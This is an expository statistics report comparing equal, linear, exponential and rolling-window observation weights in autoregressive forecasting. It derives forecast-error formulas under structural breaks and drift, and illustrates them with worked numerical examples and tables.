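# Weighting past observations in linear autoregressive forecasting: linear, exponential and equal weights

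## What does it mean to weight past observations when fitting an autoregression?

An autoregression is a linear model that forecasts a series from its own recent values. For instance, a forecaster with fifty years of monthly industrial production data can regress each month's growth on the previous month's growth and use the fitted equation to predict the next month's. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, observe that such simple models often forecast more accurately than more complex ones. Forecasters usually estimate the coefficients from past data by ordinary least squares, which weights every month equally, so a month from the 1970s counts as much as one from last year. That seems odd if the economy has changed in between.

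One remedy is to keep the model and change how much each past month counts. Linear weights rise by a constant amount from each month to the next, while exponential weights shrink by a constant percentage with each step into the past. Whether either improves on equal weights depends on how the series changes and how noisy it is.

### The model and the weighted fit

With p lags the model, AR(p) for short, is

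y_t = c + φ₁y_{t−1} + φ₂y_{t−2} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + ε_t

where c is a constant, the φs are the lag coefficients and ε_t is an error that past values do not help to predict. It is convenient to collect the constant and the lagged values in a vector x_t = (1, y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−p})′ and the coefficients in β = (c, φ₁, …, φ_p)′, which shortens the model to y_t = x_t′β + ε_t. The one-step forecast is then ŷ_{T+1} = x_{T+1}′β̂, where β̂ is the estimate of β. The forecaster already knows everything in x_{T+1} at time T, so only β needs estimating.

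An observation here pairs an outcome y_t with the lagged values x_t that precede it. A series of n values yields T = n − p such pairs. A single value can appear in several pairs, once as the outcome and up to p times as a predictor. The weights discussed below apply to the pairs.

Least squares picks the β that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared error by a weight w_t first, and minimises

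Σ w_t (y_t − x_t′β)²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives Σ w_t x_t (y_t − x_t′β) = 0, and solving for β gives

β̂ = (Σ w_t x_t x_t′)⁻¹ Σ w_t x_t y_t

*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) uses this estimator and requires the weights to sum to one. This makes different sets of weights comparable without changing the estimate, since doubling every weight doubles both sums and the factor cancels.

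Franses and Janssens (2017), in *This time it is different! Or not?*, fit a weighted autoregression without special software by multiplying each variable by the square root of its weight and then running ordinary least squares. The constant is easy to get wrong, because the column of ones needs the same multiplication. The manual chapter *Regression Analysis* handles this in a spreadsheet by entering the multipliers as a predictor and switching off the built-in intercept. Its example regresses eight quarters of warranty claims on the previous quarter's production, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.70 for each quarter further back. The multipliers are the square roots of these weights and fall from 1.00 to 0.29, so the oldest squared error counts for 0.70⁷, or about 0.08, of the newest.

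Textbooks usually introduce weighted least squares for data that differ in precision, where the weight is the inverse of the error variance. Nielsen (2025), in *Time Series Analysis*, calls its use for discounting old data a "hack", because the old observations were not measured any less accurately. The coefficient estimates are fine, but the standard formulas for uncertainty assume that the weights reflect real differences in precision, and in Nielsen's example they produce prediction intervals that look too narrow.

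### Weights on observations and coefficients on lags

A weighted autoregression has two sets of numbers that are easy to confuse because both seem to describe how much the past counts. In an AR(2) with the fitted equation ŷ_{T+1} = 1 + 0.6y_T − 0.2y_{T−1}, the lag coefficients 0.6 and −0.2 describe how the next value depends on the last two. They can be negative and need not sum to any particular value. The observation weights determine how much each of perhaps three hundred past pairs counts when the forecaster estimates those coefficients. In the schemes compared here, the weights are never negative and sum to one.

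So an AR(1) fitted with equal weights to three hundred observations forecasts from the latest value, and the older data affect the forecast only through β̂. Conversely, the coefficients of a model with twelve lags may be estimated almost entirely from the last few years of data. Choosing the lags and choosing the weights are separate decisions, and *Regression Analysis* presents discounted regression and autoregression as separate tools. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (Luxenberg and Boyd, 2024) combines them by using the series' own previous values as the predictors in an exponentially weighted regression, which makes it an exponentially weighted autoregression.

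### The weighting schemes

Equal weighting gives each of the T observations a weight of 1/T, which is ordinary least squares on the full sample. A rolling window gives equal weight to the most recent R observations and zero to earlier ones. Artemova and colleagues treat it as a basic weighting scheme, with weights of one and zero, and Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, group rolling regressions with exponential weighting as methods that downweight older data.

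Linear weights are proportional to an observation's position in the sample, so the second-oldest counts twice as much as the oldest and the tenth-oldest ten times as much. They are perhaps more familiar from moving averages than from regression. The *Example* page for linear smoothing in Oracle's software documentation averages recent sales using weights that decline linearly and sum to one. In this report, linear weights apply the same pattern to the squared errors of a regression.

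Exponential weights are proportional to γ^(T−t), where the decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each observation counts γ times as much as the one after it, so a smaller γ makes the weights shrink faster with age, and γ = 1 gives equal weights. The table shows the weights for a sample of six observations.

| Scheme | Weight on observation t | Weights for T = 6, oldest to newest | Effective sample size |
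|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/T | 0.167 each | 6.0 |
| Rolling window, R = 3 | 1/R for the last R, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.0 |
| Linear | 2t/(T(T+1)) | 0.048, 0.095, 0.143, 0.190, 0.238, 0.286 | 4.8 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | (1−γ)γ^(T−t)/(1−γ^T) | 0.016, 0.032, 0.063, 0.127, 0.254, 0.508 | 2.9 |

The last column measures how much data a scheme effectively uses. If observations are independent with a common variance σ², their weighted mean has variance σ²Σw_t², while an unweighted mean of n observations has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = 1/Σw_t², the number of equally weighted observations that would estimate the mean just as precisely. Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026), in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, call this the effective sample size and note that the formula is often named after the statistician Kish. For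 a regression with several predictors, it is a good approximation only when the predictors keep roughly the same spread throughout the sample.

With exponential weights and a long history, the effective sample size levels off at (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 39 observations at γ = 0.95. Some authors instead use the sum of the weights when the newest one equals 1. This is about 1/(1−γ), or 20 for the same γ, and Vansteenberghe (2026) calls it the "effective window" in *Quantitative methods in finance*. Luxenberg and Boyd prefer the half-life, the number of periods over which a weight falls by half, which is 13.5 here. A reader comparing papers needs to know which measure each one uses.

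### Exponential smoothing as a regression on a constant

Many readers will have met exponential weights in exponential smoothing, a method that forecasts a series by a weighted average of its past values. It is a special case of the weighted estimator. Suppose the model has no lags at all, only a constant: y_t = c + ε_t. Then x_t = 1 in every period, the first sum in the formula is Σw_t = 1, and what remains is

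ĉ = Σ w_t y_t = (1−γ)/(1−γ^T) × (y_T + γy_{T−1} + γ²y_{T−2} + …)

The forecast of the next value is ĉ. In a long sample, γ^T is negligible, so the new forecast equals (1−γ) times the latest value plus γ times the previous forecast. *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting* describes the procedure as an average of the most recent observation and the value computed one period before.

In a regression on a constant alone, the observation weights are also the coefficients on past values in the forecast, but this is no longer true once the model contains a lag. The constant-only case probably accounts for much of the confusion between the two kinds of weight.

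Exponential weighting is older than its use in autoregressions. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2006) traces it to Robert G. Brown, a US Navy analyst who built a model for tracking submarines in 1944 and adapted it in the 1950s to forecast demand for spare parts. The Navy adopted it for its inventories because it needed less data storage than a moving average. Charles Holt independently developed a similar method and described it in a 1957 memorandum. Brown published his first book in 1959 and a second in 1963, which presented the method as discounted least squares, another name for exponentially weighted regression, and used it to fit trends and cycles as functions of time. According to Luxenberg and Boyd, work published in 1971 extended Brown's method to linear regression with other predictors, which can include lagged values of the series. An article from the Society of Actuaries (2026)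 recommends exponentially decaying weights, combined with shrinkage of the coefficients, as a quick tool for short-term forecasting.

### Breaks, drift and the measure of success

If the coefficients and the error variance never changed, there would be little reason to discount old data. Pesaran and colleagues distinguish two ways coefficients can change. In a structural break, they shift suddenly and then stay constant until the next break. The error variance can also change this way. The time between two breaks is called a regime. With drift, the coefficients change a little every period, for instance as a random walk, where each period's coefficient equals the last one plus a small random step.

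Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. As Vansteenberghe points out, if the coefficients could take any value in any period, each new observation would add new unknowns, and no amount of data could determine them. A weighting scheme is one way to limit how the coefficients can vary. Using a rolling window, for example, amounts to assuming that they were constant over the last R observations and that nothing earlier is useful.

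Forecasters usually compare weighting schemes by their mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A scheme's relative MSFE is its MSFE divided by that of equal weights, so a value below 1 means the scheme did better than equal weights. The MSFE measures forecast accuracy, which is different from how well the model fits past data. Discounting older observations can lower the MSFE by reducing the influence of outdated data, but it can also raise it by making the estimate noisier.

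### A seven-number example

Consider the series 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.458. Each of the first few values is half the one before. After the value 2, each is nine-tenths of the one before. The series thus follows an AR(1) with no constant and no noise, whose coefficient breaks from 0.5 to 0.9, and the true next value is 0.9 × 1.458 = 1.31. The seven values make six observations:

| Observation | Previous value, x | Next value, y | y/x | x² | xy |
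|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 256 | 128 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 3.24 | 2.916 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 1.458 | 0.9 | 2.624 | 2.362 |

With one predictor and no constant, the weighted estimator reduces to φ̂ = Σwxy / Σwx². Equal weights give 176.88/345.86 = 0.511. For linear weights, multiply the rows by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 before adding, which gives 259.15/479.95 = 0.540. For exponential weights with γ = 0.5, multiply them by 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which gives 11.72/19.24 = 0.609. (The weights need not sum to one here, because the scale cancels.)

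| Scheme | Total weight on observations 4–6 | Their share of Σwx² | Estimate of φ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.9% | 0.511 | 0.75 |
| Linear | 71% | 10.0% | 0.540 | 0.79 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 89% | 27.3% | 0.609 | 0.89 |
| True values | | | 0.9 | 1.31 |

The exponential scheme does best, and on this one forecast its squared error is 56% of that of equal weights. Its pre-break share, the total weight on observations from before the break, is only 11%, but its estimate has still moved barely a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.9.

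The reason is that xy = (y/x) × x², so the estimate is an average of the ratios y/x in which each ratio counts in proportion to wx², not w. In the column of squares, the oldest observation has an x² of 256, nearly 100 times the newest observation's 2.6. Five steps of halving reduce the oldest weight only 32-fold, so the oldest observation still counts about three times as much as the newest. If the predictors had been of similar size throughout, the same three sets of weights would have given estimates of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.86.

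Faster decay improves the estimate but reduces the effective sample size. In the first regime x² falls by a factor of four at each step, so γ must be as low as 0.25 just to make those three observations contribute equally. At that value the estimate rises to 0.83, but the effective sample size falls to 1.7. A rolling window over the last three observations recovers 0.9 exactly, but adding one more observation, the pair (4, 2), lowers the estimate to 0.65. Vansteenberghe notes that this is a general drawback of rolling windows, since the estimate jumps whenever an influential observation enters or leaves.

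The forecast depends on the model as well as the weights. Exponential smoothing of the same seven values, again with γ = 0.5, is a regression on a constant alone, and it forecasts 1.87. The weighted autoregression's forecast was too low, but this one is too high because a constant cannot represent a series that is still falling.

The example favors heavy discounting because its series has no noise. Any single observation from after the break is enough to determine the new coefficient exactly, so discarding the rest loses no accuracy. With noisy data, an estimate based on two or three observations can easily be further from the truth than one that includes some outdated ones.

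## Why can giving old data less weight reduce forecast error?

Discounting reduces the influence of outdated observations but makes the estimate noisier. For a series whose mean jumps once, a short formula shows which effect is larger.

### The case for equal weights

Take again the model with only a constant, y_t = c + ε_t, where the forecast is a weighted average of past values. The weights sum to one, so the average is an unbiased estimate of c whatever they are. Its variance is σ²Σw_t², and

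Σw_t² = 1/T + Σ(w_t − 1/T)²

The last sum is zero for equal weights and positive for any other weights. For example, dropping the older half of the sample raises the variance of the estimate from σ²/T to 2σ²/T.

The Gauss–Markov theorem extends this to regression. If the coefficients and error variance are constant and the errors are uncorrelated, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators that are linear in the outcomes. Hansen (2022), in *A Modern Gauss–Markov Theorem*, proved that this also holds for nonlinear unbiased estimators. Weighted least squares is unbiased under these conditions, so its variance cannot be lower. Inverse-variance weights, which Alexander Aitken justified in 1935, do help if the error variance differs between observations, but they depend on how noisy an observation is, not on how old it is.

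These results are exact when the predictors are fixed or can be treated as fixed. The predictors in an autoregression can't be treated this way because they are earlier outcomes, so fixing them all would fix every outcome except the last. Least squares estimates of the lag coefficients are biased in small samples, often considerably. In large samples, the argument for equal weights still holds. *Adaptive Estimation of Autoregression Models with Time-Varying Variances* proves that in a stable autoregression, weights based on estimated error variances are asymptotically efficient, performing as well as weights based on the true variances. The weights based on the true variances are equal if the error variance is constant.

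Having to estimate the coefficients of an AR(1) adds little to forecast error when observations are weighted equally. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, give the large-sample MSFE as σ²(1 + 2/T), where the 2 reflects the two estimated coefficients and is an average over possible latest values of the series. If the latest value equals the mean, an error in the lag coefficient barely affects the forecast and the 2 falls to 1, while at two standard deviations from the mean it rises to 5. With unequal weights, the effective sample size approximately replaces T. So if the process has not changed, a forecaster with 300 observations who discounts down to an effective sample size of 39 raises the MSFE by about 4%.

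### One jump in the mean

Now let the mean jump once. It equals c₁ up to observation T_b and c₂ afterwards, including the period to forecast. The errors are independent with variance σ², and λ = (c₁ − c₂)/σ is the break size. Write s for the pre-break share. The weighted average is then

ŷ_{T+1} = s c₁ + (1 − s)c₂ + Σw_tε_t = c₂ + s(c₁ − c₂) + Σw_tε_t

The outcome is y_{T+1} = c₂ + ε_{T+1}, and subtracting the forecast gives the forecast error:

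e_{T+1} = ε_{T+1} − s(c₁ − c₂) − Σw_tε_t

The next step is to square this and take expectations. The middle term is a fixed number, and the other two are independent of each other with mean zero, so all the cross-products average to zero. What remains is σ² + s²(c₁ − c₂)² + σ²Σw_t². Dividing by σ² gives the scaled MSFE, which Pesaran and colleagues use as the starting point for their analysis of breaks:

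**scaled MSFE = 1 + λ²s² + Σw_t²**

The first term, 1, is the variance of next period's error, which no weighting scheme can reduce. The second is the squared bias, which comes from including observations from before the break, when the mean was different. The third is the estimation variance, which equals one divided by the effective sample size. The weights affect the bias only through their total on observations from before the break, so weight just before the break adds as much bias as the same weight at the start of the sample. The direction of the jump doesn't affect the squared bias, because λ is squared.

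With equal weights, s equals b, the fraction of the sample before the break, and the formula becomes 1 + λ²b² + 1/T. Suppose the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the error, and 90 of 100 observations precede the jump. Then the scaled MSFE is 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82. Nearly all the avoidable error is bias, which contributes 0.81, while estimation variance contributes only 0.01. Using only the ten observations since the break increases the variance tenfold, to 0.10, but removes the bias, so the scaled MSFE falls by about 40%, to 1.10.

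The table shows the same calculation for rolling windows of different lengths and for smaller breaks. Each sample has 100 observations, ten of them after the break.

| Window length | Pre-break share | Estimation variance | MSFE, λ = 0.25 | MSFE, λ = 0.5 | MSFE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 12 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 1.085 | 1.090 | 1.111 |
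| 20 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 1.066 | 1.113 | 1.300 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.020 | 1.060 | 1.180 | 1.660 |
| 100 (equal weights) | 0.900 | 0.010 | 1.061 | 1.213 | 1.820 |

Relying on the latest observation alone is worse than ignoring the break, even when the jump is a full standard deviation. Keeping some data from before the break can also reduce forecast error. At λ = 0.5, a window of 12 does slightly better than a window of 10, because the two outdated observations reduce the error from variance more than they increase the error from bias. At λ = 0.25, the full sample is almost as good as the best window, and both do better than using only the new data. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that using some pre-break data can also be optimal in regressions with several predictors.

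If the error variance changes along with the mean, the third term changes too. If the standard deviation of the old errors is q times that of the new ones, the squared weights on old observations are multiplied by q², with λ measured in units of the new standard deviation. The case for discounting old data is therefore stronger when the old errors are more variable than the new ones (q > 1) and weaker when they are less variable (q < 1).

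### The break-even rule

A scheme has a lower MSFE than equal weights when λ²s² + Σw_t² is less than λ²b² + 1/T. Rearranging gives

**λ²(b² − s²) > Σw_t² − 1/T**

The left side is the reduction in squared bias and the right side is the increase in estimation variance. The right side is never negative, by the identity for Σw_t² above. The condition therefore fails whenever there is no break or the scheme puts at least as much total weight on the old regime as equal weights do. Linear and exponential weights leave some weight on every old observation, so they remove only part of the bias. How much they remove depends on when the break happened.

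For a window that contains exactly the post-break data, s = 0 and the sum of squared weights is 1/(T(1 − b)), so the rule simplifies to Tb(1 − b)λ² > 1. With 100 observations and a break halfway through, any jump larger than 0.2 standard deviations justifies discarding the old half. If only ten of the 100 observations follow the break, the threshold is 0.33, and if only one does, it is about 1. Discarding the old data therefore helps least immediately after a break, when the bias is largest but there are very few new observations. For a given b, a longer sample lowers the threshold because more observations follow the break.

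Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive the corresponding threshold for regression and turn it into a statistical test. Their test checks whether the coefficients changed enough for the post-break sample to forecast better than the full one, whereas an ordinary break test checks whether they changed at all. If the break date is known, this raises the 5% critical value from 3.84 to 7.00. In a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series, breaks that matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicates.

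In a regression, a break matters to the extent that it changes the forecast, and that depends on the current values of the predictors. Suppose the lag coefficient of an AR(1) changes but the mean of the series does not. If the latest value equals that mean, the old and new coefficients give the same forecast, so the break is harmless for that period.

### Dependent data and other kinds of change

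The formula assumes a single break and independent errors. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, relax both assumptions. They study excess risk, the expected loss of the fitted model minus that of the best possible predictor for the next period. With squared errors this is the MSFE without the unavoidable noise, so the 1 in the formula drops out. For a weighted mean they give an exact expression:

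excess risk = Σ_iΣ_j w_iw_j Cov(ε_i, ε_j) + (Σw_tc_t − c_{T+1})²

The mean can follow any path here, and the errors can be correlated. Positive correlation increases the first term because neighbouring observations partly repeat each other. In one simulation, the mean rises from −0.05 to 0.05 with 256 of 2,048 observations remaining, and the noise is plus or minus 0.35. The break is only about 0.29 standard deviations, yet the best window covers roughly those last 256 observations. Because the sample is so long, dropping seven-eighths of it still leaves enough data to estimate the mean well.

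For regression models, including autoregressions, Brock and Nagler prove an upper bound with the same two parts. Imagine fitting the model with the chosen weights but without any sampling noise. The result would be the best predictor for a weighted mixture of past conditions. The learning error is the squared distance between the actual fitted model and this noise-free one, and the drift error is the squared distance between the noise-free one and the best predictor for the next period. Then

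excess risk ≲ learning error + drift error

where ≲ means "at most a constant times". The learning error depends on the effective sample size, the complexity of the model and the dependence in the data. The drift error depends only on the weights and on how conditions have changed, so collecting more data under the same past conditions would not reduce it.

For a linear model with k coefficients, the learning error is at most of order k log T × Σw_t², or k log T divided by the effective sample size. Apart from the logarithm, this has the same form as the 2/T for the AR(1). With the logarithm, the bound holds for every scheme in a family at once, so it remains valid if the forecaster tries several decay factors on past data and keeps the best. Across the family, the largest weight multiplied by the effective sample size must stay bounded, which rules out schemes that are too uneven. This product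 is 1 for rolling windows, at most 2 for exponential weights and less than 1.5 for linear weights.

For a window of length R that extends past a break d observations ago, the bound is

excess risk ≲ k log T / R + C²Δ²(1 − d/R)²

The expression in brackets is the pre-break share. Δ replaces λ and measures the typical distance between the predictions of the best models for the two regimes. The factor C is larger when the predictors take different values in different periods, as they did in the seven-number example.

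When the best model changes gradually, the drift error grows with the effective sample size. If the best model moves by at most κ per period, the drift bound for exponential weights is proportional to κ² times the square of the effective sample size. The learning error is inversely proportional to the effective sample size, so balancing the two gives a best effective sample size proportional to κ^(−2/3). If the drift is one-eighth as fast, the best effective sample size is about four times as large.

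The results require the outcomes, predictors and loss to be bounded. This strictly excludes normally distributed errors, although Brock and Nagler note that standard arguments would relax this requirement. The predictors must also vary enough in every period. Finally, the data must be mixing, meaning that observations far apart in time are nearly independent, which rules out a random walk.

An upper bound also has limited use for choosing weights, because the scheme with the lowest bound need not have the lowest error. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and ten post-break observations, setting every unknown constant to 1 gives a bound for a mean with 4.6/R where the exact formula has 1/R, because the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. This exaggerates the benefit of a longer window so much that the bound is lowest for the full sample, where the true MSFE is 1.213, compared with 1.090 for a window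 of 12. The bound also depends on Δ, which the forecaster does not know. Brock and Nagler leave open how to connect data-driven weights to the drift error.

### Random shifts between periods

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive an equality for large samples instead of a bound, but they need a specific model of change to do so. In their model, the data in each period come from a randomly distorted version of one common distribution. Some kinds of observation become more frequent than in the common distribution and others less. The multipliers W that describe these distortions follow a stationary time series, so they vary around a fixed average. If v_k is the weight on the period k steps back, the expected excess risk is proportional to

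E[(W_{T+1} − Σv_kW_{T+1−k})²] + Σv_k²r_k

The first term measures how much the weighted past differs from the next period. The second is estimation variance again, and r_k is larger for periods with fewer observations. The constant of proportionality depends on the prediction problem but not on the weights, so the forecaster can ignore it when choosing them.

Several familiar schemes minimise this expression under different conditions. If sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If the shifts dominate and W follows an AR(1) with coefficient φ, the best scheme gives the latest period a weight of φ and spreads the remaining 1 − φ equally over all periods.

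Exponential weights appear when the shifts dominate and W also contains short-lived disturbances. One period is then not enough to tell whether a shift will last, so averaging over several works better. W follows an ARMA(1,1) process, which is an AR(1) whose error also depends on the previous disturbance, with a coefficient θ smaller than φ. In a long history, the best weights are (φ − θ)θ^(k−1) plus an equal amount for every period. Each equal amount is tiny, but together they sum to (1 − φ)/(1 − θ). With φ = 0.95 and θ = 0.9, half the total weight is in the exponential part, which shrinks by 10% with each period further back, and the other half is spread evenly over the entire past. The distant past remains useful because the shifts are temporary and conditions keep returning towards the common distribution, a reason that would not apply after a permanent break.

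Jeong and colleagues estimated weights from the data and tested them on 15 stock market indices. They predicted the next day's volatility from four measures of the current day's volatility, refitting the linear model weekly from 2006 to 2012. The estimated weights gave significantly lower squared errors than either pooling or a ten-week window, but their errors did not differ significantly from those of exponential weights (p = 0.57). The estimated weights also looked roughly exponential on average, which Jeong and colleagues suggest may explain why exponential weighting works in practice. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because they required the weights to decline with age and capped the largest one at a value taken from exponential weights.

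Their theory also doesn't fully fit a single autoregression. It assumes many independent observations within each period, but an autoregression has one new observation per date, and each depends on the last. Grouping dates into longer periods only partly solves this. In the volatility test, each weekly group contained only four or five days.

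## How do linear and exponential weights differ?

Linear weights spread over the whole sample, so their effective sample size grows as observations are added, while that of exponential weights with a fixed decay factor soon stops growing. The two schemes can give similar forecasts in a short series, but they respond very differently to a recent break in a long one.

### Linear weights

*Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) writes the effective sample size as (Σw_t)²/Σw_t², which works for weights on any scale. The positions 1, 2, …, T can therefore serve as linear weights without rescaling. They sum to T(T+1)/2 and their squares sum to T(T+1)(2T+1)/6, so

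**effective sample size = 3T(T+1)/(2(2T+1)) ≈ ¾T**

The estimation variance is therefore about 4/(3T) for linear weights, compared with 1/T for equal weights. Linear weighting adds about 1/(3T) to the scaled MSFE, and this increase shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

For the pre-break share, add up the first T_b positions and divide by the total:

**pre-break share = T_b(T_b+1)/(T(T+1)) ≈ b²**

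If a fraction b of the sample precedes a break, equal weights put a share b of the total weight on the old regime, while linear weights put about b² on it. Linear weights therefore always give the old regime less weight, but the reduction is small just after a break, when b is close to 1. They reduce a 90% share to 81%, and a 99% share only to 98%.

Since the bias is proportional to the pre-break share, linear weights multiply the squared bias by about b². So with b = 0.9, their MSFE is at least 81% of that of equal weights, however large the jump is. By the break-even rule, the smallest jump that justifies linear weights is about 1/(b√(3T(1−b²))) standard deviations.

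Linear weights have no parameter to tune, so a forecaster can't choose a bad value but also can't discount old observations faster. If the process shifts to a new regime, observations from the old regime keep more than half the total weight until about 29% of the sample comes from the new one. That takes 38 new observations after 90 from the old regime, and 373 after 900.

### Exponential weights

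The half-life H solves γ^H = 0.5, so H = ln 0.5 / ln γ. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) defines its weights directly as 0.5^(age/H) and cites half-lives from a few days to several hundred days in earlier work on financial returns.

The effective sample size follows from two geometric series. The unscaled weights sum to (1−γ^T)/(1−γ) and their squares to (1−γ^{2T})/(1−γ²), which gives

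**effective sample size = (1+γ)/(1−γ) × (1−γ^T)/(1+γ^T)**

In a long sample the second factor is close to 1, so the effective sample size is about (1+γ)/(1−γ), or about 2.9 half-lives. Some software takes a "span" S instead and sets γ = (S−1)/(S+1). Solving for S gives (1+γ)/(1−γ), so the span equals the long-sample effective sample size. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) uses a span of 20, which means γ = 19/21.

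For the pre-break share, suppose that d observations follow the break. A formula for cumulative weights from Donker van Heel and Shephard (2026), in *Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics*, implies that the newest d observations hold (1−γ^d)/(1−γ^T) of the total weight. The rest is

**pre-break share = (γ^d − γ^T)/(1−γ^T) ≈ γ^d**

With exponential weights and a long sample, the old regime still has half the weight one half-life after the break, and a quarter after two. The length of the old regime makes almost no difference. At γ = 0.95, the old regime's share falls below half after 14 new observations, whether 90 or 900 came before them.

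| Decay factor γ | Half-life | Effective sample size, long sample | Effective sample size, T = 100 | Pre-break share, T = 100, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 19 | 19.0 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 | 38.5 | 0.596 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 99 | 75.8 | 0.789 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 199 | 92.4 | 0.849 |

The long-sample formulas are inaccurate when γ is close to 1 and the sample is short. At γ = 0.99, they give an effective sample size of 199 from 100 observations, which is impossible.

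With a fixed decay factor, discounting past observations of a stable series raises the MSFE no matter how long the series is. At γ = 0.95, estimation variance still adds about 2.6% after a million observations.

That loss of accuracy is much smaller if γ is chosen from the data and can move towards 1. McCarthy and Jensen (2014), in *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data*, simulated 4,000 series of 500 observations with a constant mean and chose the decay factor for each from its past forecasting performance. Excluding the noise in the outcome itself, which had a standard deviation of 1, the root mean squared error was 0.054 with discounting and 0.045 with a simple average. With that noise included, discounting raised the MSFE by only about 0.1%.

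McCarthy and Jensen weight each observation's likelihood, which for normally distributed errors amounts to weighting the squared errors. They call linear decay the "most obvious alternative" to exponential decay and report that it also performs well. They prefer exponential decay partly because it gives simpler formulas for many common distributions. In their supplement, they also try a version that switches between the two.

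### A recent break in a growing sample

In the table below, the number of observations since the break stays at ten while the old regime gets longer. The mean has jumped by one standard deviation of the error, and γ is 0.95.

| Sample length T | Effective sample size, linear | Effective sample size, exponential | Pre-break share, linear | Pre-break share, exponential | Relative MSFE, linear | Relative MSFE, exponential |
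|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.867 | 0.813 |
| 100 | 75.4 | 38.5 | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.918 | 0.759 |
| 300 | 225.4 | 39.0 | 0.935 | 0.599 | 0.969 | 0.714 |
| 1,000 | 750.4 | 39.0 | 0.980 | 0.599 | 0.990 | 0.699 |

At 50 observations the schemes are fairly close. At 1,000, linear weights reduce the MSFE by only 1% relative to equal weights, while exponential weights reduce it by 30%. The exponential forecast hardly changes between 100 and 1,000 observations. Its relative MSFE improves mostly because the equally weighted forecast gets worse as outdated data accumulate.

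If a forecaster applies linear weights within a rolling window, their effective sample size stops growing and stays at about three-quarters of the window length. The effective sample size of exponential weights grows, rather than staying fixed, if the half-life is a set fraction of the sample size, because γ then rises towards 1 as data arrive.

### Small and large breaks

The size of the break matters too. The next table keeps T = 100, b = 0.9 and γ = 0.95. Linear weights have an estimation variance of 0.0133, compared with 0.0259 for exponential and 0.0100 for equal weights.

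| Break size λ | MSFE, equal | MSFE, linear | MSFE, exponential | Relative MSFE, linear | Relative MSFE, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no break) | 1.010 | 1.013 | 1.026 | 1.003 | 1.016 |
| 0.25 | 1.061 | 1.054 | 1.048 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 1.213 | 1.178 | 1.115 | 0.971 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 1.820 | 1.671 | 1.382 | 0.918 | 0.759 |
| 2 | 4.250 | 3.643 | 2.448 | 0.857 | 0.576 |

(These values come directly from the MSFE formula. A table in Pesaran and colleagues prints 0.883 for exponential weights at λ = 1, but their own formula gives 0.759 at the decay factor they state.)

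Linear weights beat equal weights when λ exceeds about 0.15, and exponential weights do so above about 0.19. Exponential weights overtake linear ones at about 0.20. Linear weights are therefore the best of the three only for jumps between roughly 0.15 and 0.20 standard deviations, where their advantage over the better of the other two is at most about 0.2%.

Linear weights are still a cautious choice when the forecaster doesn't know λ in advance. If nothing has changed, they lose 0.3% here, compared with 1.6% for exponential weights. If the mean has recently jumped by half a standard deviation, they gain 2.9%, compared with 8.1% for exponential weights.

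### Does the shape matter?

In the tables above, exponential weights with γ = 0.95 differ from linear weights in shape and also have a smaller effective sample size. Choosing γ so that the estimation variances match isolates the effect of shape. At T = 100, this requires γ of about 0.98, which gives an effective sample size of 75.8, compared with 75.4 for linear weights.

| Observations since the break | Pre-break share, linear | Pre-break share, exponential, γ = 0.98 | MSFE at λ = 1, linear | MSFE at λ = 1, exponential |
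|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.789 | 1.671 | 1.636 |
| 50 | 0.252 | 0.267 | 1.077 | 1.084 |
| 80 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 1.015 | 1.019 |

Exponential weights do better if the break happened within about the last 40 observations, and linear weights do better if it is older. This is because exponential weights shrink by the same percentage at every step back in time, while linear weights shrink by a larger percentage at each step. In a sample of 100, the newest observation gets only 1% more linear weight than the one before it, but the second-oldest gets twice as much as the oldest. Linear weights are therefore nearly equal for recent observations and close to zero for the very oldest.

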